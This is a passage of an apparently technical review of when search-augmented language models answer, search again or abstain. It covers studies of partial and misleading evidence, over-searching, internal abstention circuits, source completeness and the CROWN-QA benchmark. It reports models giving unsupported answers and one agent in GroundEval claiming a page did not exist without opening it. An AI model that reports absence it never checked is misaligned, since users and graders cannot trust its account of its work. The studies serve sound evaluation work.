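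| Model | Abstained: neither found | Abstained: one found | Abstained: both found | Accuracy when answering: neither | Accuracy when answering: one | Accuracy when answering: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% | 15.8% | 37.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.3% | 35.8% | 3.6% | 24.2% | 49.3% | 67.9% |

When the search found one of the two relevant paragraphs instead of neither, Qwen abstained half as often and Gemma a third as often. Accuracy also improved, but both models answered so many more questions that they gave more wrong answers overall. Multiplying the columns shows that Gemma answered 41% of questions wrongly when the search found neither paragraph and 52% when it found one. Qwen's rate rose from 21% to 33%.

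The scoring probably exaggerates the effect. It required an exact match with the reference answer, so it marked some correct answers as wrong, and there were more correct answers to mismark when the search had found something. Some questions in the middle group may also have needed only one of the two paragraphs. The prompt also contradicted itself by telling the models that the paragraphs contained the answer, then telling them to reply "I DO NOT KNOW" if the paragraphs did not. Answers could only be a word, a name or a number, so the models could not give a partial answer and state what was missing.

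Larger models do react to missing evidence. Banerjee and colleagues asked five frontier models 38 answerable questions about research papers. The models declined to answer 24–40% of them when given retrieved passages, compared with 13–18% when given the full papers. Many of those refusals were reasonable responses to failed searches.

### A phrase that could be the answer

One relevant paragraph may have so much influence because it contains a phrase that could pass for the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, which plants a plausible wrong answer in a passage, offers some support for this because it tests the same models on the same questions under several conditions.

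The test used 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the missing-evidence condition, the model received five highly ranked passages from the search that did not contain the answer. In the misleading condition, one of the five was a genuine supporting passage with the answer replaced by another of the same type. For a question about who sang a song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer", with the rest of the passage unchanged. A clean swap was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

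When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered about 1% or less of the questions with missing evidence. They answered 41.6% of those with a misleading passage, and 63% of these answers repeated the planted error. So these models rarely answered just because the passages were on topic, but they often did when a passage had a phrase of the right type where the answer would be.

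When the search had found nothing relevant, the small models in von Däniken and colleagues' test answered much more often than the models in the misleading-context test. A likely reason is output format, since the misleading-context test required every response to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain". Even without any instruction about abstaining, two of its three models answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence. Requiring an explicit choice may be a simple precaution, although nobody has compared the two formats directly.

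More elaborate checks reduced the errors but had serious drawbacks. Two of them had the model answer both from the passages and from memory. In one, the system abstained if the two answers differed; in the other, it abstained if a separate model judged that any passage contradicted the answer from memory. Both checks accepted the passage-based answer when the answer from memory was uncertain.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with sound passages |
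|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare the answer with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check the passages against memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Comparing the answer with the model's memory discarded half of the questions the model had answered correctly from sound passages. Both checks also depend on that memory, which was right on only 12.0% of these questions.

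Answering from the altered passage may not be a mistake, since a careful person who had never heard of Tami Lynn would also say "Anne Archer". The result is more useful as evidence of what triggers an answer. In the Parasite example, a search that returned only the birth passage would supply a year of birth but nothing connecting it to the film. A model that responds to the presence of a suitable year might well reply "1969". This is a conjecture about partial retrieval, because the test removed either all of the needed passages or none, and von Däniken and colleagues do not report which of the two paragraphs their searches found.

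### Evidence that only looks informative

Text can also lead a model to answer even when it doesn't contain the answer. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve frontier models questions that no available evidence could settle, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, call a web search tool that covered only the past, or decline. Declining was the right response, and the prompt listed it as an option, describing it as telling the client that the outcome was unpredictable.

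Across 40 cases, the models chose to answer 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators (statistics that traders compute from past prices and volumes). The rate fell to 3.5% when the panel was for a different company, so a table of numbers alone was not enough to make the models answer.

Aggarwal then ran an experiment on 24 new events, varying whether the numbers were true. The false values came from the same asset on other dates, adjusted so that they were consistent with one another and the models could not detect the change.

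| Panel shown | Models chose to answer |
|---|---|
| Short panel, true | 24.5% |
| Full panel, true | 37.6% |
| Full panel, false indicators | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure false | 36.8% |

False figures worked as well as true ones. The version in the first row, which the paper sometimes calls "no panel", showed a price, a recent change and two indicators, so the comparison measures what a longer panel adds to a short one. In a separate test with cryptocurrencies, seven of the models answered 0% of the time with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

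Most of these answers expressed little confidence. The 54.0% counts every decision to answer, including those that gave a probability close to 50%. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count, the figure is 7.5%. A client who hears "53% likely to rise" has not been badly misled. Still, the answers were slightly worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250.

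The models behind the average also behaved very differently. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, answered 4.2% of the time with the short panel, 62.5% with the full one, and 70.8% when the indicators were false. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma answered at least 88% of the time regardless of what they were shown. Four models never answered, though one of these, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly produced output that the scoring software could not read. The last two showed only a weak effect. So a buyer can't tell whether a model has this weakness just from knowing that it is a frontier model.

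Aggarwal ruled out some obvious explanations. The models could read the panels, since they were right 99.9% of the time on questions that the same kind of panel did answer, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. More evidence also hardly changed their probability estimates. As the evidence grew from nothing to a full panel, the rate of answering rose by 48 points, but the average distance of the stated probability from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. The models could usually recognise an unpredictable question if the prompt asked them to. An instruction to classify the question first cut the rate of answering from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

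The last comparison is the most useful for people who build agents because it suggests that these models can often recognize when the evidence cannot settle a question, but do not reliably act on this when deciding whether to answer. The size of the effect may be different with partial retrieval because, unlike in forecasting, another passage could complete the evidence.

### What searching itself changes

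A search agent collects its own evidence, and each search adds text that may look informative. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Duke University, examined whether access to search makes models less likely to abstain.

OverSearchQA is a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones ask about the future or unsolved problems ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The answerable questions were chosen to match each kind in length and meaning, so that a model could not separate the two groups by style. Because the unanswerable questions are unanswerable in principle, the test shows how search affects a model's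 willingness to answer, but not how the model handles partial evidence.

Nine models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, answered the questions with and without search. With search, they could make up to ten queries to a copy of Wikipedia.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on answerable questions, nine models | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstained on unanswerable questions, published average | 54.7% | 47.7% |
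| Abstained, average recalculated from the nine models | 53.6% | 47.7% |
| Abstained, Hermes 3 3B alone | 60.8% | 27.5% |
| Abstained, the other eight models | 52.7% | 50.2% |

The paper reports that search raises answer accuracy by 24.0% and lowers abstention accuracy by 12.8%. These are relative changes, equal to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. The published average for abstention accuracy without search doesn't match the individual rows in the same table, which average 53.6%, making the loss 5.9 points. Nearly two thirds of that loss comes from Hermes 3 3B, a small model that almost stopped abstaining once it could search. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average while gaining 12.6 points of answer accuracy, and one of them, Kimi K2, abstained slightly more often with search.

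For most of these models, search slightly worsened abstention but greatly improved accuracy. The larger problem was that, even without search, they answered almost half of the unanswerable questions from memory. They were especially poor at noticing missing details, abstaining on 27.7% of the underspecified questions without search and 22.0% with it.

Xie and colleagues also raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at a limit of about seven, and then declined slightly. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Overall accuracy, the average of the two, was 57.4% with no search, 60.9% with up to three, and 60.1% with up to 19.

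Cost kept rising. They measured it in tokens per correct response:

cost per correct response = Σ (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses

A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one. The weights reflect typical prices. The cost rose from 722 with no search to 9,120 with a limit of 19 searches. The absolute values are hard to interpret, because the same model cost only about 1,020 in the main test with up to ten searches, but the upward trend is clear enough.

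To count unnecessary searches, researchers took questions that each model had handled correctly and cut its search history short to find the fewest searches that gave the same outcome. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. The excess is about 70%, but it amounts to roughly one unnecessary search for every four questions. More reasoning had little effect on abstention, with o4-mini abstaining on 46.6% of unanswerable questions at low reasoning effort and 45.4% at high effort.

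The content of the retrieved documents mattered more. Xie and colleagues used a language model to sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, for instance by stating that something is unknown. Six models abstained only 16–20% of the time when all the classified documents seemed to support an answer, but 89–99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was none. Only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer, probably because people rarely publish a page to say that a fact is unavailable.

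The comparison overstates the effect of such documents, perhaps because the questions they appear with are easier to recognise as unanswerable. Adding ten artificial ones per question to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that the added documents ranked too low or were outnumbered by others.

Changes to the prompt worked better:

| Method, average of six models | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
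|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Show examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Add documents stating that there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% |

I think raising abstention by 10 to 13 points is worth a loss of less than 2 points of accuracy in most applications. But even with the best method, the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

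Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini up to eight other questions before the one they scored. When the earlier questions were all answerable, the model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable final question. When they were all unanswerable, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly. Users may therefore be more likely to get an unsupported answer after the model has answered several questions well.

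Repeated searching can still improve an agent's answers. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on chemistry questions that require up to four linked facts. The models did better when they searched step by step than when they were given all the correct passages at once, by as much as 25.6 percentage points. Their failures included stopping at the wrong time, following a chain of irrelevant facts, and missing the evidence for the last link, which is easy to overlook when the agent has found all the earlier ones.

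### The decision inside the model

Aggarwal's results suggest that a model can carry information about whether a question is answerable without acting on it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this gap inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used three sets of questions: some with no known answer, some that a given paragraph did not answer, and multi-hop questions from MuSiQue with one supporting document removed, which left the model with only partial evidence.

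Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Nguyen and colleagues identified 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient", and treated all others as the beginning of an answer. They then defined a margin for each input x:

Δ(x) = highest score among answer tokens − highest score among abstention tokens

If the best answer token scores 12 and the best abstention token scores 9, the margin is +3, which favors answering. The sign of the margin matched the model's subsequent choice to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

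The margin was higher for an answerable input than for an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. But it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable inputs, with model averages ranging from 11% to 41%.

A language model builds up its output in layers, each of which adds to a running total, so the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components. To find the source of these errors, they attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable inputs and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. The components that mattered for the decision were those whose gates resisted this pressure. These components, a median of 5.2% of the total, are the "circuit" of the title.

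Components that promote answering tended to come earlier than those that promote abstaining. Even when a model ended up abstaining, its running total favoured answering through about the first 80% of the layers, then fell sharply. On this account, a model answers wrongly when the late correction is too weak to reverse the early lean. Amplifying each group gave this account some support. A tenfold boost to the answer-promoting group almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but even a thousandfold boost to the abstention-promoting group left many mistaken answers.

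Disabling the answer-promoting components, however, made models abstain less often. It switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, and it made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable inputs. These components therefore seem to help models tell the two apart as well as push them to answer. The models also erred in both directions, leaning towards abstaining on 32% of answerable inputs, about as often as they leaned towards answering unanswerable ones. A moderate boost to the abstention-promoting group reduced mistaken answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

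The model's components contain more information than its final decision uses. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it reduced mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Aggarwal found a similar gap using six open models' numerical estimates of their predictive edge on each question. A threshold on these estimates separated answerable from unpredictable questions with 83.7% accuracy, while the models' own choices were right 67.9% of the time.

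It is less certain how widely these findings apply. The classifier also beat the margin on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and on two question sets that it had not seen in training. This is good evidence that the internal signals are useful beyond the original ten models, but weaker evidence that an early lean and a late correction explain the errors of larger ones. Nobody has run the circuit analysis on a frontier model, whose components outsiders cannot inspect. The analysis also covers only unanswerable inputs, so it does little to explain wrong answers to questions that the evidence does settle. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that training and evaluation reward guessing, which might account for the lean towards answering, but the circuit analysis does not test the cause of that lean.

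The margin's main limitation for search agents is that it measures a model's inclination at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. An agent may reason at length, run several searches and reread the results before it answers, and each step changes the input to the next decision.

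## When does finding nothing justify answering "no"?

When evidence is missing, an agent should usually search again or abstain, but sometimes the absence justifies answering "no". For example, suppose the question is "Did Parasite win the Academy Award for Film Editing?" and the retrieved passage mentions only Best Picture. If the passage comes from a review, the film may have won other awards that the reviewer left out. If it is the Academy's full list of the film's awards, the answer is "no".

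Finding nothing supports answering "no" only if the source is complete within its own scope and that scope includes everything the question asks about. The Academy's list meets both conditions for the question above. Its scope is too narrow for "Did Parasite win any award for its editing?", because other bodies also give editing awards. Source coverage, or how completely a source covers what a question asks about, therefore depends on both the source and the question.

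### Closed and open worlds

Database researchers have two standard ways of treating facts that a source does not list. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a small database entry on Marie Curie that lists only Polish citizenship. The closed-world assumption treats anything unlisted as false, so the answer to whether she was an Australian citizen is "no". Under the open-world assumption, the answer is unknown because the entry does not list it either way.

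Neither assumption works everywhere. Under the closed-world assumption, a system would also deny that Curie was a French citizen, although she was. Under the open-world assumption, it can never infer a "no" from a missing entry. A company can reasonably treat its list of employees as complete, but nobody can treat the web that way.

The usual compromise is to treat only some parts of a source as closed. One shortcut assumes that if an entry lists any value for a property, it lists them all. That works for birthplaces, since everyone has only one, but if Curie's entry lists only Polish citizenship, the shortcut would wrongly imply that she was never a French citizen. A completeness assertion is more precise because it names the closed part. If a database marks its list of the people Curie advised as complete, the absence of Louis de Broglie means that she did not advise him, but the assertion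 doesn't cover other properties, such as her awards. A trusted count can also show that values are missing. If Curie won 37 awards and the entry lists two, it has about 5% of them.

### A test that changes only the source coverage

Search agents rarely get such assertions in a formal language, so they have to judge from ordinary text whether a source is closed. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a benchmark for this judgment. In every item, the evidence shown to the model lacks the thing the question asks about. The model must answer "certified negative" if the evidence justifies "no" and "unknown" if it doesn't.

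Let S(q) be the scope of the question q, and S(E) the scope that the evidence E claims to cover. The correct label is:

- certified negative, if E is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that S(q) lies entirely within S(E);
- unknown, otherwise.

"Certified" is relative to the evidence. If an official index has accidentally dropped a paper, "certified negative" is still the correct label.

In the paper's main example, the question is whether any paper in any track of MLConf 2024, a fictional conference, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees the same titles each time, and none of them contains the phrase. Only the description of where the titles came from changes.

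| Source of the titles | Complete for its own scope? | Scope contains all tracks? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search, all tracks | no | yes | unknown |
| Official index, all tracks | yes | yes | certified negative |
| Official index, main track only | yes | no | unknown |

For the main-track index, the most useful reply would be "no main-track paper has that title, but the index omits the other tracks", which CROWN-QA has no label for.

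The synthetic part of the benchmark has 2,500 matched pairs about student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules, and catalogues. Both versions in a pair have the same question and listed facts. In the first version, the evidence is complete and covers the question. In the second, the evidence is partial for half of the pairs, and for the rest it is complete but for the wrong scope, such as a different period, population, or attribute.

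Min and colleagues also vary how the text conveys its coverage, so that a model cannot succeed just by spotting the word "complete":

- **Explicit:** the text calls itself the complete list.
- **Paraphrased:** it is "the official registry of all" such items.
- **Implicit:** only the type of source gives a clue, such as "master index" against "highlights digest".
- **Adversarial:** the text mentions a complete source, but does not establish that the list shown covers the question.

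### How often models got it wrong

The table gives two error rates. The false "no" rate is the share of "unknown" items that the model labelled as certified negatives, and the needless "unknown" rate is the share of certified negatives that it labelled "unknown".

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B: false "no" | Qwen3.5-9B: needless "unknown" | Claude Haiku 4.5: false "no" | Claude Haiku 4.5: needless "unknown" | Gemma 4 12B: false "no" | Gemma 4 12B: needless "unknown" |
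|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37.2% | 21.6% | 40.8% | 11.8% | 76.0% | 0.9% |
| Rule | 26.9% | 13.2% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Rule, step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 7.8% | 24.8% | 4.9% |
| Rule, "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0% | 30.6% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 31.0% | 6.8% |
| Rule, then check the answer | 8.8% | 42.3% | 16.6% | 13.1% | 51.8% | 2.0% |
| Certificate | 20.4% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 55.6% | 1.9% |
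| Certificate, step-by-step reasoning | 24.6% | 4.0% | 17.6% | 6.6% | 40.3% | 1.6% |

Min and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly trades one error for the other. This fits Qwen's self-check well, which cut false "no" answers to 8.8% but left 42.3% needless "unknown" answers. Combining the rule with step-by-step reasoning worked better than their conclusion suggests. Compared with no rule, the combination lowered both errors for Qwen and Haiku. For Gemma, it cut false "no" answers by two thirds and raised needless "unknown" answers by four percentage points.

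The errors that remain are concentrated in one place. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models labelled both versions of a pair correctly this often:

| Type of pair | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete or partial, explicit | 94.9% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Complete or partial, paraphrased | 97.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Complete or partial, implicit | 8.7% | 15.1% | 6.4% |
| Complete or partial, adversarial | 33.3% | 75.6% | 61.5% |
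| Right or wrong scope, all wordings | 77.6% | 87.0% | 75.0% |

Flipping a coin for each label would get 25% of pairs right, and no model reached that on the implicit pairs with any of the seven prompts. The models usually treated a master index as complete, but they treated a highlights digest as complete too. The 312 implicit partial items are an eighth of the items whose correct answer is "unknown", yet they account for roughly 38% of Qwen's false "no" answers in this condition, 47% of Gemma's and 78% of Haiku's. The rule counts a source as complete only if the text indicates that it is, and nothing in the text indicates that a "briefing summary" is complete. Some of the labels are still debatable, since such a summary might happen to list everything.

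Min and colleagues report that partial evidence is harder for models than evidence with the wrong scope. This is true on average, but the order reverses when the text states its coverage outright. The models then got 95–100% of the partial pairs right, compared with 75–87% of the scope pairs. The scope figures combine all four wordings, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a clear statement of scope may not be enough for a model to compare it correctly with the question.

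Under the certificate prompts, a model fills in three fields instead of giving a label: the scope of the question, what the evidence covers and how completely, and a true-or-false verdict. Min and colleagues traced each wrong verdict under the plain certificate prompt to the earliest field with an error. That field was the description of the evidence in 50% of Qwen's 858 errors, 45% of Haiku's 606 and 72% of Gemma's 1,438. About a quarter of each model's errors began with a misreading of the question's scope. In 31% of Haiku's errors, both descriptions were adequate but the verdict was wrong. An automatic check assigned these causes, and the fields are the model's written answers, not a record of its reasoning. Compared with the rule alone, the certificate made Qwen and Haiku more accurate overall and Gemma less accurate.

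### The same test on real documents

The second part of CROWN-QA has 533 sets of real documents, 266 from conference proceedings in computational linguistics and 267 from US drug labels. Each set pairs a question about whether an exact phrase appears in a given scope with three versions of the evidence, none of which contains the phrase. For example, one question is whether the Warnings and Precautions section of an atropine label contains "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees either the full section, one complete subsection about blood pressure, or the label's Highlights, which state that they do not include everything.

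For proceedings, the question covers two collections of papers. The model sees both full title indexes, one full index, or a selection of titles from both. These are the shares of correct labels with the rule and step-by-step reasoning:

| Evidence shown | Correct label | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings: both full indexes | certified negative | 88.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
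| Proceedings: one full index | unknown | 99.6% | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Proceedings: selected titles | unknown | 66.5% | 27.8% | 3.4% |
| Drug label: full section | certified negative | 94.8% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Drug label: one subsection | unknown | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Drug label: Highlights | unknown | 97.4% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

Again, the models did well when the document declared that it was incomplete, and two of the three did badly when they had to infer this. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. Given the rule without reasoning, Qwen labelled every proceedings item "unknown", while Gemma labelled almost every one a certified negative. With the certificate, Qwen got more than 90% right on all three proceedings versions, so a small model can do the task. With the same prompt, however, Haiku scored 12.0% and Gemma 1.9% on the selected titles.

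All three models are small, and larger ones may infer coverage better. Either way, developers of search tools should probably include the coverage in the text, because models use it when it is there.

### Absent from where?

An agent that reports "there is no such record" could mean several things. Wu and Zhang (2026) distinguish three absence claims in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, a paper on auditing automated actions. The paper contains constructed cases rather than experiments, but the distinctions also apply to search. Suppose a company asks an agent whether a supplier sent its insurance certificate by 1 June.

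| Claim | What it means here | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from this retrieval | None of the returned passages is the certificate | The search results |
| Absent from everything inspectable | The certificate is nowhere in the records open to the agent | Grounds for believing that the inspection included every record that could qualify |
| Never received | The certificate did not arrive by 1 June | A history of what arrived, or proof that the company deletes nothing |

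The last claim does not follow from the one before it, because the certificate may have arrived in May and disappeared when the mailbox deleted old messages. A record can also arrive late. In Wu and Zhang's worked case, a record is due at time 30 and arrives at time 40. An auditor who checks everything at time 31 correctly reports it missing, and one who checks at time 41 correctly reports it present, but the supplier missed the deadline in both cases.

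Top-k search can support only the claim about what was retrieved. The agent sees only the k highest-ranked passages, so it cannot tell a certificate at rank k + 1 from a certificate that does not exist. Raising k only moves the cut-off. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran observe in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) that the search does not signal a failure either.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, works out what an agent may conclude when it sees only part of a result. Suppose a database query returns a page of 100 accounts and reports an exact total of 343. A claim is certain if it holds for every full result consistent with that page and total. The agent can be certain that there are 343 accounts, but even if none of the 100 is in Ohio, it can't be certain that none of the 343 is, because it hasn't seen the other 243. If 12 of the 100 accounts pass some filter, between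 12 and 255 accounts in the full result pass it. An ordinary top-k search reports no total, so the agent can't calculate an upper bound this way.

### What a tool would have to report

To support a claim about everything inspectable, a search tool would have to report at least:

- the scope it searched, including any collections it could not reach;
- the date and version of the index;
- the filters it applied, such as track, year or the user's access rights;
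- the cut-off, meaning how many items matched and how many it returned;
- the matching method, since an approximate index can skip items that match.

For the MLConf question, a search result of "exact phrase compared with all 412 titles in the official index of every track, final version; 0 matches" would justify a "no", but "twenty best results returned" would not. Some environments already guarantee a complete check. *ALFWorld*, a simulated household described in text, lists everything visible in a container once an agent opens it. The agent in *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) accepts that an object is absent only after such a listing, and only for that container.

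Reporting these facts takes extra work. Zhang points out that an exact count may require scanning well past the first page, and that establishing such evidence can take as much work as the query itself. Some approximate indexes now come with guarantees about the share of matches they find, but these guarantees do not show that the tool searched the right collection.

Even when a search correctly returns no results, it rules out only matches for that query. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of tools for scientific databases, describes an agent looking for clinical trials with violations of a US reporting law. The agent searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" and found nothing, when it should have searched for "FDAAA 801". In another database, an agent misjudged how complete its results were because they were spread over several pages.

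An agent can also claim absence without looking in the obvious place. In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro whether anyone in a simulated company had created a certain wiki page on a given day. The agent said no and cited a different page. It had never opened the page it was asked about, which was one of eleven documents the test required it to consider. Two other models graded the reply without seeing the search log and gave it 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1. On 39 questions about whether something had happened, the agent scored 0.36 with its search tools and 0.49 without them. These results come from one model in one simulated company, but they suggest that a shallow search can produce worse answers than no search.

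### "Probably not"

People say "no" all the time without a complete source, and often they are right to. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, expects an agent to conclude that a report does not exist if a broad search finds no reference to it. Under the CROWN-QA rule the answer would be "unknown". Probability gives a middle course. Let p be the probability, before searching, that the report exists, and r the probability that the search would find it if it did. After an unsuccessful search,

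P(does not exist) = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − r)].

With p at 0.5, finding nothing raises the probability that the report doesn't exist to 91% if the search would find an existing report nine times out of ten (r = 0.9), and to 67% if it would find one half the time (r = 0.5). If r is 1, the "no" is certain, which is the case that CROWN-QA certifies. If r is 0, the probability stays at 50%.

In practice, r can be near zero. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a mathematical result is new by searching for earlier proofs. Its developers searched two theorem indexes by exact name for twelve earlier works they already knew about. Neither index contained any of them, so better ranking could not have helped. The missing works tended to be old, established results, which mathematicians are most likely to prove again without realizing it.

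Finding nothing is much better grounds for answering "probably not" about a famous report by a large institution than about an obscure theorem. But an agent usually has to guess r, and the user can't tell from a fluent "no" that it guessed.

### Who vouches for completeness?

The alternative to guessing is for someone to declare what a source covers. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) argued early on for publishing such declarations in machine-readable form. Darari, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment*, then built a tool for adding them to Wikidata, the volunteer-edited public database. Wikidata listed all three crew members of Apollo 11, for example, but had no way to record that the list was complete.

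Their method also handles multi-hop questions. Suppose a database lists Tony and Ted as the crew of a fictional Apollo 99 and Toby as Tony's child, and a user asks who the crew's children are. The database alone supports only "Toby, and perhaps others". If someone also declares that the crew list, the list of Tony's children and the empty list of Ted's children are all complete, software can check each crew member and conclude that Toby is the crew's only child. Without the declaration about Ted's children, the answer is again "Toby, and perhaps others".

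Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, proposes a broader, machine-readable record of which regions of knowledge a database covers, the sources and date of that coverage, and which regions its maintainer claims are complete. A system would identify the regions each question needs and, if one were missing, decline to answer and name the missing region. Nobody has built this yet. Zappa says the main open question is how coarse the regions can be before these refusals become unreliable.

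No single party can confirm every step from an empty search to the answer "no". The search tool can report its filters, cut-off and index date. Only the source's maintainer can say whether the index includes every paper that the conference accepted, and Zappa stresses that the maintainer must declare this because software cannot infer it from the contents. The agent must still judge whether the declared scope covers the question. Zhang adds that any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the adapters, the software that passes descriptions of results to the agent.

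Volunteers and subject experts could both supply declarations of completeness for a public database. Darari and colleagues acknowledge that these can be wrong or go out of date, and suggest recording an author, a reference and a time for each. Dates matter most for lists that can grow. Unlike a list of the Apollo 11 crew, a complete list of a living scientist's awards may become incomplete within a year.

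When nobody will declare a source complete, software can estimate its completeness from indirect signs, such as whether a list has stopped growing or whether its subject is well known. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method that combines such signs. On a scale where 100% means no errors, it scored 90–100% for nine of ten properties in two large databases, all except spouses. Scores were lower, at 45–75%, for judging whether a prose passage lists everything. Such an estimate can support a "probably not", but it should not be recorded as a declaration of completeness, because a mistaken declaration makes every later search that finds nothing return a confident "no".

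## How should an agent choose between answering, searching again and abstaining?

An agent that has estimated how likely its answer is to be right must still decide whether to give that answer, search again or abstain. The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how likely another search is to help. If the agent knows these quantities, it can find the best choice with simple arithmetic, so most of the difficulty is in estimating them.

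### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the answer is right with probability p, answering is worth on average

p − λ(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
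| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

When λ = 0, an agent should answer every question, however unlikely it is to be right. Many benchmarks score answers with λ = 0. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that such scoring gives models and the labs that train them an incentive to attempt every question.

The formula gives abstaining a value of zero. But if the agent names the director of Parasite and says that his birth year is missing, its reply is worth more than zero. If such a reply earns b points, the threshold rises to (λ + b) / (1 + λ). With λ = 3 and b = 0.4, the agent should give a definite answer only if its probability of being correct is above 85%. If abstaining leaves the user worse off, for example by sending them to an archive for an hour, b is negative and the threshold falls.

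### What another search is worth

Suppose λ = 3 and an agent's current answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. Answering now has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. Searching again subtracts 0.05 points and has a 0.3 chance of finding a passage that raises the chance of being right to 0.95. If the search finds no such passage, the chance of being right falls to 0.45.

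- With the passage, answering is worth 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80.
- Without it, answering is worth 0.45 − 3 × 0.55 = −1.20, so the agent abstains and gets 0.
- Searching is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.19, the best of the three options.

The chance that the answer is correct falls after a failed search because not finding an expected passage is evidence against the answer. The chances after a successful and a failed search, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the current estimate: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.6. If an agent expects searching to raise its confidence on average, it is either underconfident now or will be overconfident after searching.

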